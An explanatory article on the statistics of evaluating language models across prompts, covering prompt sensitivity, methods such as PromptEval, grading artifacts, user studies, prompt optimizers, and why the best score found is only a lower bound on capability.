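With one prompt, the standard error can't fall below 5 points however many questions the evaluator adds. Spreading the same 200 questions over 20 prompts removes most of that error and requires no extra model calls. Running every question with every prompt takes 20 times as many calls and improves the estimate only slightly. Mizrahi and colleagues used a version of the spread design for the OpenAI models. They gave each question a randomly chosen paraphrase, scored the whole set and repeated this 20 times.

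Most of the error that remains in the full grid comes from the choice of questions. Whether to count it depends on which kind of accuracy the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that might have been included. An evaluator who only wants benchmark accuracy can drop the question term, which lowers the standard error for the full grid from 3.0 points to about 1.2.

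The report covers tests of 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models tested on GPQA-Diamond, part of the GPQA science test, differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could correctly claim that one model beat another on those questions without having good evidence that it is better at graduate-level science.

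Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, their accuracy varied more from question to question, but they answered any given question more consistently, which the averages alone would not show.

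NIST's two measures generalize over questions, but the same distinction applies to prompts. An average over 20 given paraphrases can estimate performance on those 20 very precisely, but it estimates performance across all the prompts people might write much less precisely.

### Estimating the whole distribution

Two models with the same average score can give users very different results. One might score 60% with every prompt, while the other scores 90% with half of them and 30% with the rest. An evaluator needs a score for each prompt to see this difference, which takes many model calls. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running all of them with 100 templates takes about 1.4 million calls for each model.

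Polo and colleagues developed a method called PromptEval that scores a small fraction of the prompt–question pairs and predicts the others. In its simplest version, each prompt i has one parameter, θᵢ, for how well it works, and each question j has one, βⱼ, for how hard it is. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

A prompt with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on a harder one with β = 2. Educational testers have long used the same formula, the Rasch model, with pupils in place of prompts. The method has four steps:

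1. Choose pairs at random, but so that every prompt gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of prompts.
2. Run those pairs and fit the parameters to the right and wrong answers, which is an ordinary logistic regression.
3. Estimate each prompt's score by combining its observed answers with the predicted probabilities for the questions it skipped.
4. Read the percentiles from the list of estimated scores.

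Averaging the observed results for each prompt would not work. With a budget equal to two ordinary MMLU evaluations, each of the 100 templates gets about five questions per subject. If every template had a true accuracy of 60%, noise alone would spread the raw scores from about 20% at the 5th percentile to 100% at the 95th. PromptEval accounts for the difficulty of the questions each prompt happened to get. Its better versions also use features of the prompt's text, so that results from one prompt improve the estimates for similar ones.

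With this method, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the percentiles across 100 templates on MMLU using two ordinary evaluations, and they report needing two to four across their three benchmarks. For a single task, they could usually estimate the median from 200 answers, about 1% of the full grid, but the extreme percentiles needed more. A newer method in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimated the distribution with less error than the basic version of their method at every evaluation budget, when neither used outside information about the prompts.

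The basic formula assumes that a better prompt is better on every question. A request for step-by-step reasoning might help with algebra and hurt with simple recall, and a single parameter per prompt can't represent that. The error probably matters little for the median of a large set of prompts, but it is a reason to test a few prompts on every question.

Suppose the method estimates a 5th percentile of 48%, a median of 62% and a 95th percentile of 70%. Then one prompt in twenty scores below 48%, half score below 62%, and one in twenty scores above 70%. Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance. They suggest that the 95th percentile is what an expert prompt engineer could achieve and that the 5th is relevant to users who know little about prompting.

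Their reading of the median is sound if the prompts are a fair sample. Their readings of the two extremes also assume that experts write prompts like the best in the set and beginners write prompts like the worst. A hundred machine-made templates may contain nothing as vague as a beginner's request or as good as a prompt that an expert has refined over an afternoon. It is safer to read the 48% as the score that 95% of the prompts in this set reach.

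Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Averaged over the 57 subjects, scores varied relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored highest with every template. But within single subjects, the gap between a model's best and worst templates averaged about 10 points for most models.

Much of that 10-point gap could disappear on new questions. A subject has about 250 questions on average. If 100 templates had the same true accuracy of 65% and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would still be nearly 7 points by chance. In NIST's terms, the gap in benchmark accuracy is real, but the gap in generalized accuracy is probably smaller.

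### How much of the sensitivity is real

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work comes from the grading method. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 machine-written templates and compared conventional grading with grading by another model. The conventional methods either looked for an answer in a fixed format or ignored the written reply and took the option the model gave the highest probability. For the alternative, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the reply, and asked whether the reply's answer matched the correct one.

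Under conventional marking, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, on the school science questions in ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the model judge. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 with conventional marking to 0.92 with the model judge.

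The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, are especially persuasive because the conventional grader there could already recognize equivalent expressions. Rankings were almost equally stable under that grader and a model judge, with correlations of about 0.96. The stability on the other benchmarks is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of using a model as judge.

This weakens some of the older evidence, including part of the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, who required an exact match on the BIG-bench tasks. But a better grader would not necessarily remove every large difference in scores they found. In one task, which was to choose which of two words rhymed with a third, text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, scored 8% when a comma came before the two options and 85% when a colon did.

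Guessing would give about 50%, so an inability to identify rhymes can't by itself explain a score of 8%. The grader may have failed to recognize the answers. Or the model may have misread the sentence, because the comma makes it unclear whether the two options are possible answers or further words to find a rhyme for. That would be real prompt sensitivity, and people who write such sentences would get worse results. Regrading the replies by hand, as with any suspected format failure, would distinguish the two explanations.

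Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions across all six benchmarks, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA Diamond, this was true of only 52%, so whether Gemma-2 answered correctly depended on the template for nearly half of these hard science questions. Random sampling of words can't explain the differences, because the model always chose its most probable next word.

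The average barely moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A small model probably guesses on many GPQA questions, and guesses change easily. Still, the paper's conclusion that models are robust applies better to averages than to individual answers. A stable average may be enough for someone comparing models, but a student who asks one chemistry question might have gotten a different answer by wording it differently.

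Using a model as the judge introduces another prompt, the judge's own. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its judging instructions, and the ranking of four models of similar ability changed in 36% of them. The model was judging open-ended replies, which are harder to assess than replies with a known correct answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the scores hardly changed. A model judge therefore seems a reasonable remedy for rigid marking if it has an answer key, but it needs more checking without one.

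Jo and Wilson found contrary evidence when they tested seven small open models on eight tasks, giving each question 20 rewordings from the collection by Mizrahi and colleagues. A model's average score on a task rose or fell by up to 15 points when the rewordings replaced the original wording. Results on individual questions deviated from their mean by 10 to 50 points on average.

The larger range is weaker evidence of sensitivity than it looks. Each rewording seems to have received a single right-or-wrong answer, at a setting that makes replies fairly random. A model with a 50% chance of success under every wording would then show an average deviation of 50 points, even though wording had no effect. The researchers also shuffled any answer options, so their order may explain some of the variation. The shifts in task averages are better evidence because each average covers many answers.

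Stronger models showed smaller shifts. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, rewording moved the results by roughly 0 to 8 points on a movie-recommendation task and somewhat more on GPQA. Jo and Wilson treat these tests as initial probes because they cover only two tasks, with five rewordings per question. The two papers suggest that careful marking removes much of the apparent sensitivity of average scores to wording, and that the remaining effect is usually a few points for capable models.

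#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so they might recover from an awkward prompt more easily. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt only asked the question, another described an expert tutor and a method to follow, and another demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, a statistical test showed that scores under the different prompts were equivalent to within 2 points.

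Three prompts are a small sample, and a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to improve. The two small models in the study, which scored between 57% and 63%, would have been a better test. Ku found no significant differences between prompts for them, but their results varied too much to establish equivalence. One had seemed sensitive to the prompt on a separate test of 77 questions, scoring 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts. On the 1,037 questions, its three scores were within 1.5 points of one another.

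*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found a more consistent effect on MATH-500, a set of math problems. All nine models did worse on paraphrased versions, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model, fell from 94.0% to 89.1%, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 94.0% to 89.2%. Such similar losses suggest that the cause lies in the questions themselves. If the paraphrasing had garbled one problem in twenty, every strong model would lose about 5 points. Alternatively, the models may have seen the original wording in training.

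*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that rate how well a robot has carried out an instruction. Turning reasoning on made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the wording of the instruction but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. A company that switches to a reasoning model should therefore measure the model's sensitivity to wording again. It can do this with little extra testing by dividing its usual test questions among 20 prompts from its own users.

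## Estimating what a motivated user would get

Motivated users reword their requests, add examples, try again and keep what works, so they should usually do better than the average over everyone's prompts. How much better depends on who they are. A bank with a month to build a system for sorting complaints and a parent trying to understand a child's blood test at midnight are both motivated, but no single score describes what both would get.

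An evaluator who wants to forecast a motivated user's results must first describe that user. Each part of the description limits the prompt search used to simulate the user.

| What the user has | What it limits in the search |
|---|---|
| Skill in prompting | The quality of the starting prompts |
| Knowledge of the subject | The facts and rules a prompt can contain |
| Labelled examples | The number of tuning items |
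| Number of attempts | The candidate prompts, or the tries at each question |
| Ability to tell a good answer from a bad one | The accuracy of the scores that guide the search |
| Tools | The pipeline |
| Time and money | The model calls and the hours of human work |

Let e, for effort, stand for the whole description. Motivated-user performance is then

M(e) = E[S(p̂ₑ)]

where p̂ₑ is the prompt such a user ends up with. If users make several attempts at each question and pick one reply, S has to be the score of that whole procedure. For users who write one prompt and stop, M(e) is just their typical performance. It can't exceed best-case performance under the same rules, but it need not rise steadily with effort, because people sometimes edit a good prompt into a worse one.

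### Matching the search budget to the user

An evaluator can estimate M(e) by running an optimizer under the user's limits:

1. Draw as many labelled cases as the user would have.
2. Start from prompts that such a user might write, and run the search with the user's pipeline and number of trials.
3. Score the chosen prompt on a large set of held-out items.
4. Repeat the whole process with fresh cases and fresh starting prompts, and average the scores.

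The third step can use thousands of questions that the user doesn't have, because the user's limits apply to choosing the prompt, and these questions only measure the result.

The earlier arithmetic for a search over 50 prompts also shows how much the budget matters. Suppose this time that true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation τ of 5 points. With σ again the standard error of a tuning score and ρ, the correlation between errors, at 0.5, the winning prompt's expected true accuracy is

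60 + c × τ² / √(τ² + (1 − ρ)σ²)

where c is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of k random draws exceeds the mean. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.04 for 500. The table gives the result in percent.

| Tuning items | 5 prompts tried | 16 prompts tried | 500 prompts tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| 150 | 65.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| 2,000 | 65.7 | 68.7 | 75.0 |

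These are true accuracies, with no selection bias in them. A laboratory that tries 500 prompts on 2,000 items can expect to find one that is right 75% of the time, and can confirm it on held-out items. The 75% would still be about 7 points too high as a forecast for someone who tries 16 prompts on 150 items. Held-out items correct for luck in the search but not for a search that was bigger than the user's. (The last column is probably too optimistic, since the supply of ever better prompts may run out.)

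For most organizations, computing is a small part of the cost of optimizing a prompt. Zehle and colleagues set search budgets in input tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and that vendors charge for. They estimate that a full search with EvoPrompt, the method behind EvoPromptGA, costs about $34 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with Claude Opus 4 at 2025 prices. Labelling cases can easily cost more, since a specialist who needs five minutes per case would take nearly 17 hours to label 200. An evaluator who matches the user's token budget but tunes on 2,000 labelled questions is therefore simulating someone with far more resources than the actual user.

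### A firm with 200 cases and a person with one question

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model decides with 68% accuracy whether an insurance policy covers a claim. The evaluator ran several 16-trial searches, like the one Aali and colleagues ran, each with 150 tuning cases, and averaged their held-out scores. An insurer with 200 labelled claims can run the same kind of search, using 150 claims to choose a prompt and 50 to check it. If its claims resemble the evaluator's, 68% is a good forecast of the accuracy it will get. That figure may even be a better guide than the insurer's own check, because a score on 50 claims has a standard error of about 6.6 points.

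A policyholder who wants to know whether her own claim is covered has one question and no answer key, so she can't score any prompts. If she writes a typical prompt, her chance of a correct answer is 60%, which is 8 points below the published score.

She can still ask twice in different words and choose between the replies. If each reply has an independent 60% chance of being right, both are right 36% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time. Let j be the probability that she picks the right reply when only one is right. Her chance of ending up with a correct answer is

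0.36 + 0.48 × j

If she can only guess, j is 0.5 and the result is 60%, the same as asking once. If j is 0.8, the result is 74%. If fluent wrong answers tend to persuade her, so that j is 0.4, it falls to 55%. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which is generous because a model that gets a policy wrong once will often get it wrong again. Her best option may be to copy the evaluator's winning prompt, so publishing the prompt with the score would help people like her.

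The insurer is better prepared than many real firms. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers teams that run agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Of the 53 deployed systems surveyed, 34% used hand-written prompts, 45% used prompts that people drafted with a model's help, and only 9% used prompts from an optimizer. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test cases with expected outputs. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks, and habits may have changed since 2025. Still, a 16-trial search on 150 cases seems closer to what a firm could do than to what most firms were doing.

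An optimizer given 200 labelled cases may still produce no gain. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) ran an optimizer for three rounds on each of six benchmarks, with GPT-4o mini both answering the questions and rewriting the prompts. The optimizer had 200 cases, half for finding errors and half for choosing between rewrites. Its prompts averaged 74.25% on new questions, compared with 74.5% for the plain starting prompts. Pasting all 200 cases into the prompt as worked examples gave 77.8%, so the labels were probably useful, but this optimizer used them poorly.

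The starting prompts already specified the answer format, which left few easy fixes, and a stronger model might have written better revisions. Still, the nearly 8-point gain in the table above depends on the search producing candidates that differ in quality. If an optimizer's rewrites are all about equally good, choosing among them adds little. A forecast for the insurer therefore has to use the same optimizer and number of trials that the insurer would use.

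#### Improving a prompt without an answer key

*Prompting in the Dark*, by He, Naphade and Huang (2025), studies people whose position is between the insurer's and the policyholder's. Twenty participants, nearly all graduate students who knew language models well, wrote prompts for GPT-4o to sort tweets about the coronavirus into five grades of sentiment. They had many tweets but no answer key. After each round they read some of the model's labels and revised the prompt, at least four times. At the end they labelled 50 tweets by their own judgement, and the researchers scored every version of the prompt against those labels.

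Average accuracy barely rose over four revisions, from 54.2% to 55.3%. Nine people's prompts improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same, which is about what would happen if the revisions made no difference. With only 50 tweets per person, the individual changes are too noisy to show who was good at prompting, but the average is more reliable. Participants still gave the tool an average of 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their prompts.

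He and colleagues also ran four optimization methods from DSPy, the software framework that Aali and colleagues used, on the participants' work. By the fourth revision, each participant had labelled about ten tweets. The optimized prompts scored between 52.6% and 55.4%, no better than the participants' own. Ten examples are far too few to rank prompts in a task with five possible answers, and the documentation for one of the methods recommends at least 300.

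Four more rounds of effort had almost no effect on M(e) when participants had no reliable way to judge the outputs, which is a reason not to assume that a user who tries harder gets a better prompt. The task was unusually subjective, though, since participants often disagreed about the right label. People can presumably spot errors more easily in a summary of a document they know well.

### Studies of people using models

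A budget-matched search still uses software in place of a person, and it usually gives the model complete questions. Real users may leave out facts, misread replies or reject good advice, and measuring the effect of these behaviors requires recruiting human participants.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement into conversations. Crowd workers had to chat with GPT-4o, or with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, before choosing an answer. They received $5 for the session and ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also ran both models on each question 50 times without a user.

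When the model had seen five worked examples and had to reply with a single letter, its score on a subject differed from that of people using it by 21 points on average. When it received the question and options and could reply freely, the difference was 10 points. About half of the apparent gap between model and user therefore came from testing the model unrealistically. The remaining difference sometimes favored users. People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%, while people using Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%.

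Chang and colleagues examined conversations about questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo runs but that a person using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, and the person failed to use it. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related but different question or left out something essential. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o classified the conversations. A model that handles every paraphrase of a complete question equally well could still fail these users.

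The study's participants had little at stake and no training, and they answered multiple-choice questions that someone else had chosen. It can't show how well a person would do after a week of practice, or with a question that mattered to them. Newer models may also be better at generating follow-up questions when a fact is missing.

Chang and colleagues tried to make such studies cheaper by training GPT-4o to imitate their participants. On new questions, the simulated users' accuracy correlated at 0.63 with that of real people using GPT-4o, up from 0.41 before the training. For people using Llama, the correlation reached 0.65, but Llama's accuracy without a simulated user correlated at 0.61. Evaluators could use simulated users to explore many values of e, provided they check a few of those values in a study of real people.

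#### Comparing the person, the model and the pair

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people alone, the model alone and people with the model on the same tasks. They also want studies to vary the users' training, the tools, the computing power and the chance to learn from repeated use. Their concern is harmful uses, but the design applies to any user. It allows a simple ratio:

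synergy = score of people with the model / the higher of the two separate scores

A value below 1 means that the person and the model did worse together than the better of them did alone.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores needed for this calculation. Ten people without a scientific background answered difficult biology questions, sometimes with help from several leading models of 2025. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, they scored 0.42 with the models' help, while the best model alone scored 0.61, a synergy of about 0.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 0.28 with help and the best model alone scored 0.21, a synergy of about 1.3.

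Both figures should be read with some caution. The researchers could identify the best model after seeing the scores, whereas the participants had to decide which one to trust as they worked, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. On Humanity's Last Exam, it may instead favor them, because a few discovered that the questions were online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. Ten people are also a small sample of novices, however many questions they answer.

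#### A laboratory trial

A benchmark score is an even less direct measure of the outcome when the user has to act on the advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them took a four-hour course in using language models. For the next eight weeks, one group had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, while the other had the internet but no language models. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three laboratory tasks.

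Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With only nine successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. On growing cells, the one core task that most people managed, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but the interval again included no effect.

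People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use does not simply bring better results, and suggest that effective use may require more prompting skill than a four-hour course provides. But the comparison is weak because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for the most help.

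The trial is good evidence that access to models with high scores on biology benchmarks did not make these novices competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show what people with a month of training could have done, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't rule out larger benefits from newer models. It also doesn't show how much the participants lost through poor prompts, since the outcome depended on their manual skill and observation as well as on the advice. Measuring that loss would require a third group with the same models and expertly written prompts.

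### Whether automatic prompt writing closes the gap

The current gap between typical and motivated-user performance may be temporary. A strong prompt used to require skill and patience, but software can now write one from a rough request. If chat products did this by default, an ordinary user would get an expert's prompt without any effort, and the gap would narrow.

*Promptomatix* (Murthy, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Salesforce tool that is meant to optimize prompts for non-experts. The user describes a task in plain language, and the program generates training examples and refines a prompt on them. The developers report results as good as or better than those of existing optimization software. But they were testing their own product, and a comparison between optimizers doesn't show how much an ordinary person would gain. The generated examples also reflect the model's interpretation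 of the task, so if that interpretation is wrong, the search will favor prompts that share the mistake.

Machine-optimized prompts mostly score higher than human-written ones in direct comparisons. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, a 2026 paper, compares hand-written starter prompts with GEPA-optimized versions for four automatic checks of a customer-support system. GEPA raised the checks' accuracy from 78% to 82%, from 69% to 89%, from 58% to 73% and from 74% to 77%. The paper's narrow margins of error reflect variation between repeated runs of the same prompts, but not the chance involved in which test cases the team used.

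The human-written prompts in these comparisons are often weak. A starter prompt is a first draft, and few people who cared about the result would stop there. In *GFlowPO* (2026), the manual prompts that the optimizer beat were short, fixed descriptions of the task, while the optimizer could learn unstated rules from training examples. The gap in scores therefore reflects a difference in effort as much as a difference between a person and a program.

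*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) makes a fairer comparison between manual and automatic prompts. The researchers expanded a one-line prompt to about ten lines, using guidelines they had developed in earlier sessions. The longer prompt raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, from 0.29 to 0.35 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.62 to 0.71 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its standard mode. The optimizer MIPRO then produced about 40 lines of instructions, with which every Sonnet model exceeded the human benchmark of 0.68. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that was at least 1.9 times its score with the manual prompt.

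Selection bias alone is unlikely to explain a jump that large, but a score as low as 0.29 suggests that the original prompt left out something basic, perhaps about the form of the answer. Krazius and colleagues started with prompts that were already clear about format and found no average gain. Optimizers probably beat short prompts and first drafts reliably, but their advantage over a careful expert is uncertain. A fair test would give a skilled person and an optimizer the same 200 labelled cases and the same budget, then score both prompts on new items.

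Even a perfect prompt-writing tool wouldn't close the whole gap. It can't supply a fact the user left out, a common problem in the *ChatBench* conversations, unless it asks the user. It also can't help the policyholder decide which of two confident replies to believe. The gap will therefore probably close soonest for firms that repeat one task and can check the results, and more slowly for people with a single unfamiliar question. If a product automatically rewrites every request, evaluators should leave the rewriter on when they estimate what users will get, because it is part of the pipeline.

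## Why the best score found is a lower bound on what the model can do

A search with the same budget as a user can estimate the score that user would get. Best-case performance is harder to estimate because it is the maximum over every allowed prompt and pipeline, and no budget is large enough to try them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different twenty-word prompts. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody knows how many of the sensible ones would beat the best prompt a search found.

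Suppose a search returns the prompt p̂. Since p̂ is one of the allowed prompts, its true score can't exceed the highest true score among them:

S(p̂) ≤ max S(p)

A true score of 65% proves that the model can reach at least 65% under these rules. To prove that it can't reach 80%, someone would have to show that no untried prompt reaches 80%.

A held-out estimate of S(p̂) can still be too high by chance, so the safest figure to quote is a lower confidence limit. If the prompt gets 65% of 400 held-out items right, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true score is above about 61%. If it gets 65% of 40 items right, that limit drops to about 53%.

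The maximum also depends on what the rules allow. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists techniques that go well beyond rewording, such as giving the model a command line, choosing the best of several replies, or having several copies of the model criticize one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Allowing more techniques can't lower the maximum, so a score from a plain prompt is still a valid lower bound if the evaluator later allows a calculator. But a score obtained with a calculator isn't a lower bound for the model without one. The rules also have to exclude prompts that supply the answers, because these would make the maximum 100% regardless of the model's ability.

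### What "upper bound" means in evaluation guidance

Official guidance often seems to describe the best score found as an upper bound. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of an evaluator who adjusts the prompt over successive runs to measure "the upper bound of a model's capability". AISI describes testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities".

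In mathematics, an upper bound is a number that a quantity can't exceed, and adjusting prompts can't establish one. The guidance uses the phrase more loosely, to mean the top of the model's range as opposed to its average. An evaluator who aims for the top gets a lower bound on where it is. The Network also notes that elicitation doesn't always aim that high, because some evaluations measure typical use.

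Loosely calling the best score found an "upper bound" is harmless among specialists, but a minister who reads that a model's "upper-bound score" is 40% may conclude that the model can't do better. The phrase "the highest score found after trying 200 prompts" is longer but much harder to misread.

### Plotting score against search budget

A curve of score against search budget gives some indication of how far the search was from the best case, which a single lower bound does not. To draw one, an evaluator saves the prompt that the search would have returned after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidates, and so on, then scores all the saved prompts on the same held-out items once the search is over. Repeating the search and averaging the scores at each budget smooths the curve. A logarithmic scale for the budget is usually best because each doubling then takes up the same width.

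The winning tuning scores are no substitute for held-out ones, because luck alone pushes the best tuning score up as the search goes on.

Repeating a search many times takes a lot of computation, but when the candidates are independent random draws, one completed search is enough to estimate the whole curve. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Show Your Work* for tuning the settings of a neural network. They wanted researchers to report the expected best score for every budget up to the one used. On a sentiment task, the curves for two models crossed. A simple statistical classifier was expected to beat a neural network when the researcher tried fewer than ten settings, and to lose with larger budgets.

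Put the B candidates in order of score, from v₁, the lowest, to v_B, the highest. If someone had tried only k of them, chosen at random, the expected best score would be

Σ vⱼ × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(B, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that candidate j is the best of the k, which happens when j is among them and the other k − 1 all come from the j − 1 candidates below it.

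This version of the formula comes from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The original formula by Dodge and colleagues in effect allows the same candidate to be drawn twice, and Tang and colleagues proved that its estimates are too low on average for any k above one.

In the made-up search over five prompts, the tuning scores were 52, 58, 60, 61 and 71. For k = 2, the probabilities are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the expected best tuning score is 64.5. To forecast performance on new questions, the evaluator should keep the probabilities, which depend only on the tuning order, and replace each tuning score with the same prompt's held-out score. Suppose the evaluator now runs the four losing prompts on the held-out questions too, and they score 55, 57, 61 and 60, while the winner scored 66.

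| Prompts tried | Expected best tuning score | Expected held-out score of that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 4 | 69.0 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 71.0 | 66.0 |

Such a curve is unreliable at its right-hand end. At k = B, the estimate is the score of a single prompt, the best one found. Tang and colleagues simulated searches of 50 trials and calculated 95% confidence intervals by the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores. By k = 20, only about 70% of the intervals contained the true value. Resampling can't produce a score higher than the best one observed, so it misses the upper tail of the distribution, which matters most for estimating a maximum. An evaluator who wants the expected best of 20 prompts should therefore try far more than 20.

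The formula also doesn't suit optimizers such as GEPA and MIPROv2, which use earlier results to write or choose later candidates. Their fortieth prompt depends on the first 39, so a random sample of their candidates doesn't represent what a shorter search would have produced. For these optimizers, the only sound method is to repeat the search.

### Curves that kept rising

Some of the best current evidence about such curves comes from cybersecurity tests, where the budget is the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt at a task, not the number of prompts tried. The token limit is also part of the pipeline, so a score at one limit is a lower bound, just as a score from one prompt is.

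In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments by the institute and the security firm Irregular. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt and gave them a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could continue beyond their normal memory limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

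An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. The earlier limits were therefore low compared with what a serious attacker could afford, though an evaluator who runs many tasks several times each pays far more in total.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work to seven benchmarks and 12 models released up to April 2026. They measured whether a curve was still rising at the largest budget with

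g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

which converts the gain from the last doubling into percentage points per tenfold increase. If a model scores 62% at 25 million tokens and 63.5% at 50 million, g is about 5. They described growth below 1 as weak.

By this measure, all ten models they tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The test used 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. However, the threshold is easy to pass. With five attempts per task, or 355 in total, two successes in the last doubling are enough to put g above 1. The tasks that models solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens are stronger evidence that the gains were substantial.

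An AI system's ability is often summarized as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this figure for one recent model on cyber tasks from around 40 minutes to around four hours. The longest tasks use the most tokens, so a low limit cuts off attempts at exactly those tasks.

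Results elsewhere are mixed. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of about 12 points when they raised the token limit from the usual 64,000 to 5 million. That average combines two conditions. The gain was 15.5 points when the program marked each answer right or wrong and let the model try again, and 8.3 points without that feedback. Such feedback is realistic in cyber tasks, because an attacker knows when a break-in has worked, but someone with a hard academic question usually doesn't have it.

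On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, nearly doubling an already large limit added only 0.3 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also found diminishing returns on four benchmarks. All four agent systems it tested kept producing better solutions up to 100 million tokens, but each tenfold increase in tokens helped less in the later part of the range.

The best score found is a lower bound on the model's capability, whether the curve is still rising or has flattened when testing stops. AISI draws this conclusion for curves that are still rising. A rising curve also shows that the bound is loose.

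### Why a flat curve isn't a ceiling

A curve can look flat while it is still rising slowly. Suppose the true accuracies of random prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points and the search always identifies the best one it has tried. Going from 100 prompts to 200 would raise the expected accuracy of the best prompt by only 0.7 points, which is too little to detect reliably with a few hundred held-out items. A noisy search improves even more slowly.

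The curve calculated from a completed search can also level off because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, their estimate approaches the highest score observed as k grows, whatever would have happened in a longer search. They make no claim about budgets beyond the number of candidates tried.

Even a real plateau shows only that one kind of search has stopped finding improvements. If a model can't multiply large numbers reliably, for example, its score on an accounting test may stay at 60% through thousands of rewordings of the prompt, then rise to 85% once it can use a calculator. The same weakness limited every rewording, so their similar scores weren't evidence of how much a calculator would help.

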